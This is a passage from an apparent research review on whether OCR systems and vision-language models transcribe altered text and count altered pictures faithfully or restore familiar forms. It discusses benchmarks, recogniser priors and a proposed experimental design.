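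Karamolegkou and colleagues concede that unfamiliar sequences could explain their results, but they think shuffling word order did little harm because intact words leave the model little to correct. Token splitting would produce the same result, because most words keep their usual tokens wherever they appear in a sentence. Comparing altered word order with altered spelling therefore can't distinguish these two explanations.

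Work on text-only models gives some idea of how badly fragments can disrupt a language model. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, swapping neighbouring letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a question but leave its words whole, lowered it only to 84.0%.

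To separate the effect of splitting words into more tokens from the effect of longer text, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B versions of 500 problems with the same average number of tokens. The model solved 66.2% of those padded with neutral words, 64.2% of those with mistyped letters and 68.2% of those with swapped letters, so swaps did less harm than padding. In the main experiment, swaps in the same share of words had lowered the same model's accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0%. The control therefore hardly reproduced the loss it was meant to explain. The researchers rely instead on a regression over 4,160 cases, in which splitting was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong.

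Those models received the fragments as input. A VLM receives an altered word as image patches, so splitting the word into fragments affects it only when it writes the word and then reads its own output as context. In the highlighted-word test by Lee and colleagues, which is closer to transcription, about five sixths of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors on scrambled words were not restorations. However, the model may often have been reading the wrong part of the page.

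To control for unfamiliarity, a researcher needs strings that are just as odd but don't come from a real word. The researcher could invent the word "plimode" and swap its third and fourth letters, the same change that turns "problem" into "prbolem", to get "plmiode". If the model's tokeniser splits "prbolem" and "plmiode" into the same number of tokens, they should be about equally hard to write, but only "prbolem" has a familiar original that the model could write instead. Tokenisers differ, so the researcher would have to match the pairs separately for each model or keep only those that match in all of them.

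### Traditional recognisers learn words as well

Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018), in *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, showed that a recogniser can learn a language prior even when none is built in. Like those in Tesseract and Kraken, their network scored characters slice by slice along a line. They trained it on 32,180 sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe* in six fonts, then tested it on 3,742 sentences from *Wuthering Heights* in three other fonts. For comparison, they shuffled the letters of each test sentence and rendered it again.

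| Test font | CER, normal sentences | CER, shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
| Comic Bold | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Times | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Arial Narrow | 0.5% | 2.9% |

A system that used only the shapes of letters should do equally well on both versions. In Arial Narrow, the shuffled text produced almost six times as many errors. The increase of 2.4 points is close to Kraken's increase of 2.5 to 2.8 points on similarly altered Arabic and Greek text. The scripts and fonts differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but a prior of this kind could account for Kraken's whole increase.

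Sabir and colleagues also tested short strings. On five-letter strings in Arial Narrow, the error rate was 0.4% for strings that were common in the training novels and 5.0% for strings in which even the pairs of letters were new. Results for common strings stopped improving at about five letters, so the network seemed to use roughly that much context. Context did not always help, since in Times the network misread more than 70% of the *e*'s in common strings of two to five letters.

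Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, studied the same problem in photographs of single words. They trained four well-known recognisers on the same data with the same image network. All four did better on words that had appeared in training than on words that hadn't, by 15.3 to 22.5 percentage points. CRNN, the one most like Tesseract and Kraken, had the largest gap, so it seemed to depend most on vocabulary.

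But the photographs of new words might have been harder to read. Wan and colleagues therefore built two training sets of about seven million images each, one showing words from a fixed list and the other showing random strings. A network trained on random strings has no vocabulary, so any gap it shows between the two groups of test words must come from other differences between them. That gap is subtracted in the last column below.

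| Decoder | Gap after training on words | Gap after training on random strings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 32.7 | 9.8 | 22.9 |
| Attention, with added context layers | 30.3 | 9.4 | 20.9 |
| Slice by slice | 18.0 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Slice by slice, with added context layers | 19.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Separate characters | 13.5 | 10.9 | 2.6 |

The attention decoder generates characters one at a time, using those it has already produced, so it is the most similar of these decoders to a VLM's. It depended on vocabulary at least twice as much as the slice-by-slice decoders did. The earlier comparison had suggested the opposite, because two attention-based systems had smaller gaps than CRNN. The two experiments also used different training vocabularies, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the reversal shows that ranking systems by how much worse they do on unfamiliar words can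 be misleading.

Training can reduce this dependence. Wan and colleagues almost halved the attention decoder's gap, to 16.9 points, by training it together with a decoder that recognises characters separately. The *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report* (2022) describes a later method that trains a network to represent a character the same way regardless of the letters around it.

Tesseract has an explicit word list in addition to whatever its network learns. Choosing a language also selects that language's dictionary, according to its manual page. The source file for the neural recogniser, *lstmrecognizer.cpp* (Smith, 2013), sets a default ratio of 2.25 between dictionary and non-dictionary words and adds a small offset "to give the dictionary a chance". A later version's search keeps dictionary and non-dictionary candidates in separate lists, so a string outside the dictionary can still be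 chosen.

Users disagree about how much the dictionary matters. In the forum thread *Dictionary?*, Des Bw (2023) reported that including a word list made no difference. Zdenko Podobny recalled in reply that dictionaries had improved results on common text by 10–15% in Tesseract's older engine, and that the usual advice was to turn them off for serial numbers. Tesseract's *A list of useful control parameters and config files* lists that engine's default penalty for words outside the lists as 0.15.

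Karamolegkou and colleagues ran Tesseract with Ancient Greek selected and list no setting that turns the dictionary off, so Tesseract presumably used one. A dictionary's bias toward real words could also help explain why Tesseract sometimes restored look-alike words in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Rerunning the same pages with `load_system_dawg` and `load_freq_dawg` switched off could test this, although any prior in the network itself would remain.

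Because of these priors, a recogniser's score shouldn't be treated as that of a pure reader. The priors don't weaken the case that VLMs depend more on expected spelling than recognisers do, because if part of Tesseract's rise in error also comes from a prior, subtracting that rise from a VLM's understates the VLM's dependence.

### Training on similar print

The recognisers' training may also have suited them better to the print. Kraken's Greek model and the program that found the lines for it were both trained on critical editions from the collection that supplied the texts for the altered pages. Tesseract's Greek model was trained mainly on typeset synthetic pages, and the altered pages were typeset too.

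The results on clean pages are consistent with such an advantage. Tesseract's median error was lower on clean typeset Greek than on scans (6.0% against 7.5%), while every VLM's was higher. LightOnOCR-1B's rose from 4.1% to 7.9%, and olmOCR-2-7B's from 6.4% to 12.0%. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets directly, because they differ in layout and other respects, but the typeset pages seem to have suited the VLMs less well.

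This alone doesn't explain why the VLMs lost more when the letters were redistributed. Ignoring accents, DeepSeek-OCR and LightOnOCR-1B had error rates of 6.0% and 6.3% on the clean pages, close to Tesseract's 5.5%, yet their errors rose about twice as much. But two systems can score similarly on normal text even if one is worse at recognizing the letters of a typeface, because it can use context to choose between similar shapes. When the words become nonsense, it loses that help and makes more mistakes, even if it never replaces a letter that it recognized clearly.

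Training both kinds of decoder on the same images, as Wan and colleagues did, holds familiarity with the print constant. With large VLMs, it takes less compute to fine-tune an existing model on the pages used to train Kraken and see how much of the difference remains. The training text would have to be unaltered, since altered text would prepare the model for the test.

### Loops, skipped lines and the wrong script

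A model that loops or skips a line makes many errors without favouring the original text. A skipped line of ten words adds about 1.7 points to the word error rate of a 600-word page, more than GPT-5.4-mini's average rise on English pages in FaithC4. The benchmark excludes nearly empty and looping outputs, but it might not exclude an output with a single missing line. Skipped lines would affect the comparison only if models skipped them more often on altered pages.

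VLMs don't necessarily omit more words than recognisers. Based on the error counts that Karamolegkou and colleagues give for the Greek scans, Kraken omitted about 11 words per thousand and the VLMs between 7 and 19. Loops can distort averages more than omissions do. When DeepSeek-OCR chose its tokens partly at random instead of always taking the most likely one, its mean error per page rose from 7.8% to 12.9%, while the median rose only from 6.7% to 7.1%. Since Karamolegkou and colleagues used medians for the altered pages too, a few runaway outputs can't have caused the large rises in error they found.

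Some general failures look like repair because the output is fluent. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen systems on real sentences in 158 scripts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 95.3% of the sentences in Latin script with at most 5% of characters wrong. No system did this for more than 7.7% of the sentences in the 148 least common scripts. A model shown Gujarati might write Devanagari, a related script used for Hindi, and a model shown Thaana, the script of the Maldives, might write Arabic.

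These models replaced unfamiliar letters with familiar ones, but they can hardly have been restoring a text they could not read. Kargaran and colleagues take the results as evidence that OCR models rely on language pretraining as much as on vision. The results don't separate the effects of the two, since a script that is rare in text is presumably also rare in training images. The prompt also asked for the transcription without commentary, which may have discouraged models from reporting that they couldn't read the script.

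Two of their scoring choices would be useful for altered pages. They record separately whether the output is in the right script, and they cap the character error rate at 100% so that one endless output can't dominate an average. Counting errors on the unaltered words of each page would also help, because loops and skipped lines affect those words too.

### Correcting because the task seems to call for it

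A request to extract the text of a page leaves open whether to correct misprints. A model may encode "prbolem" correctly and still write "problem", because people who ask for text usually want it to be readable. This kind of repair comes from how the model interprets the task rather than from a failure to use the image. An archivist would object to the repair whatever its cause, but a clearer instruction might be enough to prevent this kind.

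The prompts in published comparisons vary a good deal. Karamolegkou and colleagues followed each developer's recommendations, so they told the Qwen models to transcribe the page exactly and keep all characters, gave DeepSeek-OCR the two words "Free OCR.", and gave LightOnOCR-1B only the image, with no text prompt. Clearer instructions didn't consistently reduce the loss of accuracy. In Greek, both Qwen models lost more accuracy on redistributed letters than the two models with little or no instruction. In Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B lost the least of all the VLMs and Qwen3-VL-2B the most.

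If a model receives no prompt, its training alone determines the task. If the transcriptions it was trained on silently corrected misprints, it would have learned to correct them too, and rewording a request would not help.

To test for this, a researcher could run each page twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with an explicit instruction to keep errors. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, such an instruction reduced but did not eliminate the extra error of two Qwen models. A third prompt could ask only for the letters of one altered word, as Kawakatsu and Ishiyama did with digits, to check whether those letters had reached the decoder.

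### Passing without reading every letter

The test can also miss a model's strong prior if the letters are so clear that the prior never changes the output. Sabir and colleagues had this problem with their recogniser. Its error in the six training fonts was close to zero, so they chose other fonts in which it made enough mistakes to measure. The prior produced a sixfold difference in Arial Narrow, but they could hardly have detected it in the training fonts.

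The same may be true of strong VLMs on clean typeset pages. Gemini 3 Flash copied scrambled words faithfully in FaithC4, but it might restore some on a faint carbon copy or in a small photograph. DeepSeek-OCR's dependence on word order appeared only as compression increased, so testing only at low compression would not have revealed it.

Training on similar alterations can have the same effect. When Wan and colleagues replaced half of the attention decoder's training words with random strings, its accuracy on new words rose from 61.0% to 80.1%, while its accuracy on familiar words hardly changed (93.7% and 93.0%). Such training can make a model more faithful, but it can also teach the model to copy literally only when a page is full of nonsense, leaving it as likely as before to correct a single misprint in a normal paragraph.

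Outsiders usually can't find out whether a commercial model was trained on scrambled text, but they can test it with kinds of alteration that no public benchmark contains and vary how many appear on a page. If a model copies thirty misprints on one page but corrects the only misprint on another, it has learned to recognize pages that look like a test.

### A test that could separate the causes

A better experiment would alter a fixed share of the words on every page, for example 5%, and vary how badly each one is damaged. The mildest version would change one letter, and others would swap neighbouring letters, scramble the word or replace it with random letters. Once the original word is unrecognisable, the model should stop restoring it but should still make errors caused by unfamiliarity. Each passage would also have a clean control and a version with scrambled invented words like "plmiode",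 matched to the altered words in length and token count.

The program would compare every output with both the printed and the original text, and count loops and missing lines separately. The table shows invented results for five simplified readers, each given 1,000 words of each kind. In these results, every reader misreads ten ordinary words in a thousand unless it loops or skips lines.

| Reader | Altered words wrong | Of these, restored | Matched inventions wrong | Unaltered words wrong | Altered words wrong when told to keep errors |
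|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no special difficulty | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Repairs despite instructions | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Corrects to be helpful | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Struggles with odd strings | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Loops or skips lines | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The last four readers have the same error rate on altered words, so that rate alone cannot distinguish them. Real models would mix these behaviours. If a model got 60 altered words and 35 invented words wrong, the difference of 25 would be a rough estimate of the errors that depend on having a real original. The model should also have restored about 25 altered words to their originals. If it restored far fewer, it was probably replacing altered words with other plausible ones.

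The researcher would repeat the test at several resolutions and have people check that the altered letters are legible at each one. If the model changed more of the altered letters back as the images got smaller but stayed legible, that would be evidence of a prior that did not show in its answers on sharp print.

The baselines would include Tesseract with and without its dictionary, a recogniser trained on similar pages, and one trained on other kinds of print. Ideally, they would also include two systems with the same image encoder and training data but different decoders. Comparing those two would isolate the decoder's effect most clearly, though both would have to be much smaller than a commercial VLM.

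Four depths, three resolutions and two prompts make 24 versions of each passage, or 2,400 pages for 100 passages, not counting the controls. With 30 altered words on a page, each version would contain 3,000 altered words across the 100 passages. A model that restored 1% of them would produce about 30 repairs, give or take five or six by chance. That would distinguish it from a model that restores almost none, but not from one that restores 1.2%.

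## The same test with altered pictures

Researchers have applied the same method to pictures. They alter a well-known feature of a subject, for example by editing a picture of a dog to give it a fifth leg, and ask the model how many legs the dog has. A model that answers "four" is giving the usual number for dogs rather than the number shown, which is similar to correcting a misprint.

| | Altered text | Altered picture |
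|---|---|---|
| Original | problem | a dog with four legs |
| What the model receives | prbolem | a dog with five legs |
| Faithful output | prbolem | "five" |
| Output that follows expectation | problem | "four" |
| Other error | prholcm | "six" |

The share of answers that match the familiar fact corresponds to the repair rate in the text test. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that answers "four" from one that answers "six", since both are wrong, just as an error rate can't distinguish repair from misreading. Unlike a transcription prompt, the question points directly to the altered part.

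### Familiar subjects with one part changed

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of seven kinds of subject: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They gave birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and removed a piece from a chessboard. In each grid, one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours. There is no familiar fact to recall about the grids, so the expected wrong answer is the number that would fit the pattern. There were 464 pictures, each at three sizes.

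The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Earlier benchmarks had often put a false statement in the question, so Vo and colleagues used neutral wording such as "Count the legs of this animal." On 66 unaltered images, the models answered every question correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact or pattern instead of the picture. Those answers made up about nine in ten of the errors.

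Excluding the optical illusions, accuracy ranged from about 2% for animals and game boards to 26% for chess pieces. The 17.05% average includes the illusions, although half of those pictures were unaltered and the questions had only two possible answers. The models scored 51% on them, about what guessing would give. The average for the other six subjects is 11.4%.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture showed an animal with four legs. Accuracy fell from 100% on the originals to 25.11% on the altered pictures. This result is harder to interpret, because the right answer was always yes for an original and always no for an altered picture. A model that always said yes would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left yes-or-no questions out of its benchmark because VLMs tend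 to answer yes.

Removing the background made the subjects harder to recognise and raised average accuracy on the counting questions by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. The share of expected wrong answers fell by almost twice as much, from 75.70% to 35.12%, so the share of other wrong answers must have risen from about 7% to 27%. Here too, the drop in repair overstates the gain in faithfulness.

The image encoders seem to preserve much of the information missing from the models' answers. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting pictures. This is weaker evidence than the handwritten-digit test, because a classifier trained for one task may extract information that the model's own decoder never learned to use.

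### Matching each altered picture with its original

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares answers within 197 matched pairs from this benchmark. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly for 138 of the originals but only 6 of the altered pictures. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the original right, it gave the same answer to both pictures.

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the test beyond counting with 300 pairs of pictures. A third of the pairs change a number, a third a relation (mice hunting a cat) and a third an attribute (a blue banana). Both pictures in a pair come with the same question and the same four options, which include the right answer for each picture. Across eight models, multiple-choice accuracy averaged 66.9% on the altered pictures, 25.2 points lower than on the originals. Depending on the model, 58%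 to 86% of the errors on altered pictures were the answer that fits the original picture, compared with a third if the model picked wrong options at random.

The counting pairs show why that baseline matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 79 of 100 altered pictures and 80 of 100 originals correctly. Nine of its 21 errors on the altered pictures gave the familiar count, compared with seven expected by chance. Its counting results show almost no sign of bias, although it did favour the familiar answer on attributes. GPT-5.4 got 48 altered pictures and 90 originals right. Of its 52 errors on the altered pictures, 28 gave the familiar count, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

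The wording of some questions may have made the gap between altered and original pictures look too small. In one pair, Chen and colleagues ask what is unusual about a person's hands, and they use the same question for the ordinary hands, where the right answer is that both have five fingers. This wording hints at the alteration in one picture and is misleading for the other.

### Smaller numbers and newer models

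Counting difficulty is a larger problem in the benchmark by Vo and colleagues, because some of its subjects, such as flags and game boards, have many stripes, stars or lines. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most counts small. They made 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, with changes such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. They also marked where the altered parts are, so that later experiments could blur or emphasise specific areas.

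In a multiple-choice test, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the altered pictures. They gave the familiar count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of the errors were familiar counts. The results were similar when the models had to complete a sentence without options. Accuracy on the altered pictures was higher than in the study by Vo and colleagues, but this doesn't show that models have improved, because the pictures are different and many of the changes are larger and easier to notice, such as a giraffe with five heads rather than a dog with one extra leg.

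People scored 98.9% on the original pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, so nearly all the pictures have a clear answer. Each answer was the majority vote of 25 people who had first passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. A single unprepared person would probably do less well, because these people knew to expect strange pictures and the vote removed individual mistakes. On the benchmark by Vo and colleagues, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

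The failure persists in models from mid-2026. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, had the highest accuracy on the original pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Both it and GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July, did worse on the altered pictures than the best open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what the commercial models can do. When they switched reasoning on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. Telling all sixteen models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Similar instructions helped about as little with altered text.

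### Telling bias from poor counting

A model can get the number of legs on an ordinary dog right by recognising the dog, so a correct answer on the original picture does not show that it can count. Chen and colleagues argue that when a model succeeds on the original and fails on the altered picture, its prior knowledge has probably overridden the visual evidence. But the model may be unable to count the parts in either picture.

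The CounterCount results suggest that both problems occur. On altered pictures, accuracy was 69% when there were two parts to count and only 20% when there were seven or more. There was no such decline on the originals, presumably because the models could recall the number.

Poor counting can also produce the familiar answer by accident. Many of the edits by Vo and colleagues add or remove a single part, so a model that misses one leg of a five-legged dog will answer "four" without any bias. If a model were off by one in 20% of pictures, equally often in each direction, it would give the familiar answer for 10% of the five-legged animals. The 75.70% that Vo and colleagues observed is far higher, but a small excess of familiar answers would be hard to interpret without such an estimate.

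A better control uses the same task with objects that have no familiar answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested models on abstract shapes as well as on ordinary and altered pictures. The models did well on the simple shapes without any help, so much of their trouble with the altered pictures must have come from something other than the task itself.

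They then put worked examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the right answer. The examples covered the possible answers evenly and mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones. Such examples might lead a model that can count to look at the picture instead of answering from memory, but a few examples are unlikely to teach a model to count.

Across five tasks, including counting and naming colours, sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. On counting alone, accuracy rose 29.4 points on altered pictures but fell 6.3 points on ordinary ones. The examples may therefore have made the model avoid the familiar answer somewhat too often.

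Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the limits of the method on 450 pictures, each with 8 to 16 plain shapes. The examples gave no consistent benefit, and accuracy fell for pictures with 10 or 15 shapes. This supports their view that examples help a model use an ability it already has but do not give it a new one.

Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered pictures did not help, and some reasoning models produced text that cast doubt on whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and mixes of examples, and Wang, Wu and colleagues found that the benefit grew with the number of examples and was small in small models. Worked examples are therefore a useful check when they succeed, but when they fail, the model may still be able to count.

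Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested whether recognising the subject causes the errors. They found the visual tokens that most strongly represented the familiar answer, such as those for "peacock" in a picture of a three-legged peacock, and blocked the model from using them. This raised Gemma-4-31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%, more than blocking the same number of random tokens did.

Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in the image except the parts to be counted. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, perhaps because the parts often reveal the subject. Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question had almost no effect, so in these tests models recall the familiar number mainly because of the picture.

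### When the right answer is less certain

A researcher who typesets a page knows every character on it, but an image generator may not draw what the researcher asked for, partly because generators also favour familiar things. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. If such a picture entered the benchmark unnoticed, a model's correct answer of four would be marked wrong and recorded as bias.

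People therefore have to check every generated picture. In a strict version of this check, Wang, Wu and colleagues had two people label each picture without knowing the intended answer, and kept in the benchmark only the pictures that both labelled as intended. A reviewer who already knows that a dog should have five legs might overlook a mistake in the drawing.

Even a well-drawn picture can allow more than one reasonable answer. If a dog seen from the side shows three legs, someone asked how many legs it *has* might reasonably answer four, assuming that one is hidden. In CounterCount, models gave the familiar count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed but only 22–36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. Models could also be assuming that the missing parts are hidden, and asking for the number of *visible* legs would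 reduce that ambiguity. Some questions in CDH-Bench are harder to defend, such as one that asks for the density of a piece of foam, which a picture can at best suggest.

The expected wrong answer can be uncertain too. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) first asked each model the questions without the picture to find its default answers. Agreement between models was below 80%, so a single list of familiar answers would misjudge some of them. Text has a similar problem, since a model that corrects an altered word does not always restore the original.

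Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 questions about rare but real situations. It uses photographs where they could find them and generated images otherwise. This reduces the risk that models fail because a picture is physically impossible or badly edited. When the picture conflicted with what a model expected, GPT-5.5 gave the expected answer 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. Ma and colleagues write that larger models are no less likely to make this error, but the overall results mostly show that they are. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the rate fell from 51.5% for the smallest model to 30.0% for the largest.

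Drawing a picture with code leaves much less uncertainty about what it shows. Vo and colleagues did this for flags, boards, illusions and grids. *Chartographer* (2026) does it for charts, changing the underlying data but keeping the chart's design and the question the same. The new data determine the right answer, much as the altered text file does for a typeset page. But many charts have no familiar answer, so this test mainly shows whether a model changes its answer when the evidence changes.

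### Why pictures and text give different rates

The models in CounterCount gave the familiar answer for 39% of altered pictures, whereas, judging from FaithC4's published rates, every system restored fewer than 5% of scrambled words. The tasks are too different for these figures to show that models rely more on expectation with pictures than with text. A model can copy "prbolem" letter by letter, but to count an animal's legs it has to find them all, tell them apart and add them up, and it can skip this by recognising the animal and giving the usual number.

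The size of the change also matters. An extra leg leaves most of the animal unchanged, so it is more like a single wrong letter than a scrambled word, and single wrong letters also produced higher rates in text. GPT-5.5 gave the conventional spelling for 19% of misspelled words in scenes, not far below its 26% on ViSiP-Bench.

Narrowing the question also seems to help less with pictures. Asking about one handwritten digit alone was enough to get a correct answer, but models give the familiar number of legs even when asked only about legs. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tried to direct models to the altered part by cropping or enlarging it. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but for several open models it made little difference or lowered accuracy. The prompts mentioned the familiar fact before asking the question, which probably made that fact harder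 to ignore.
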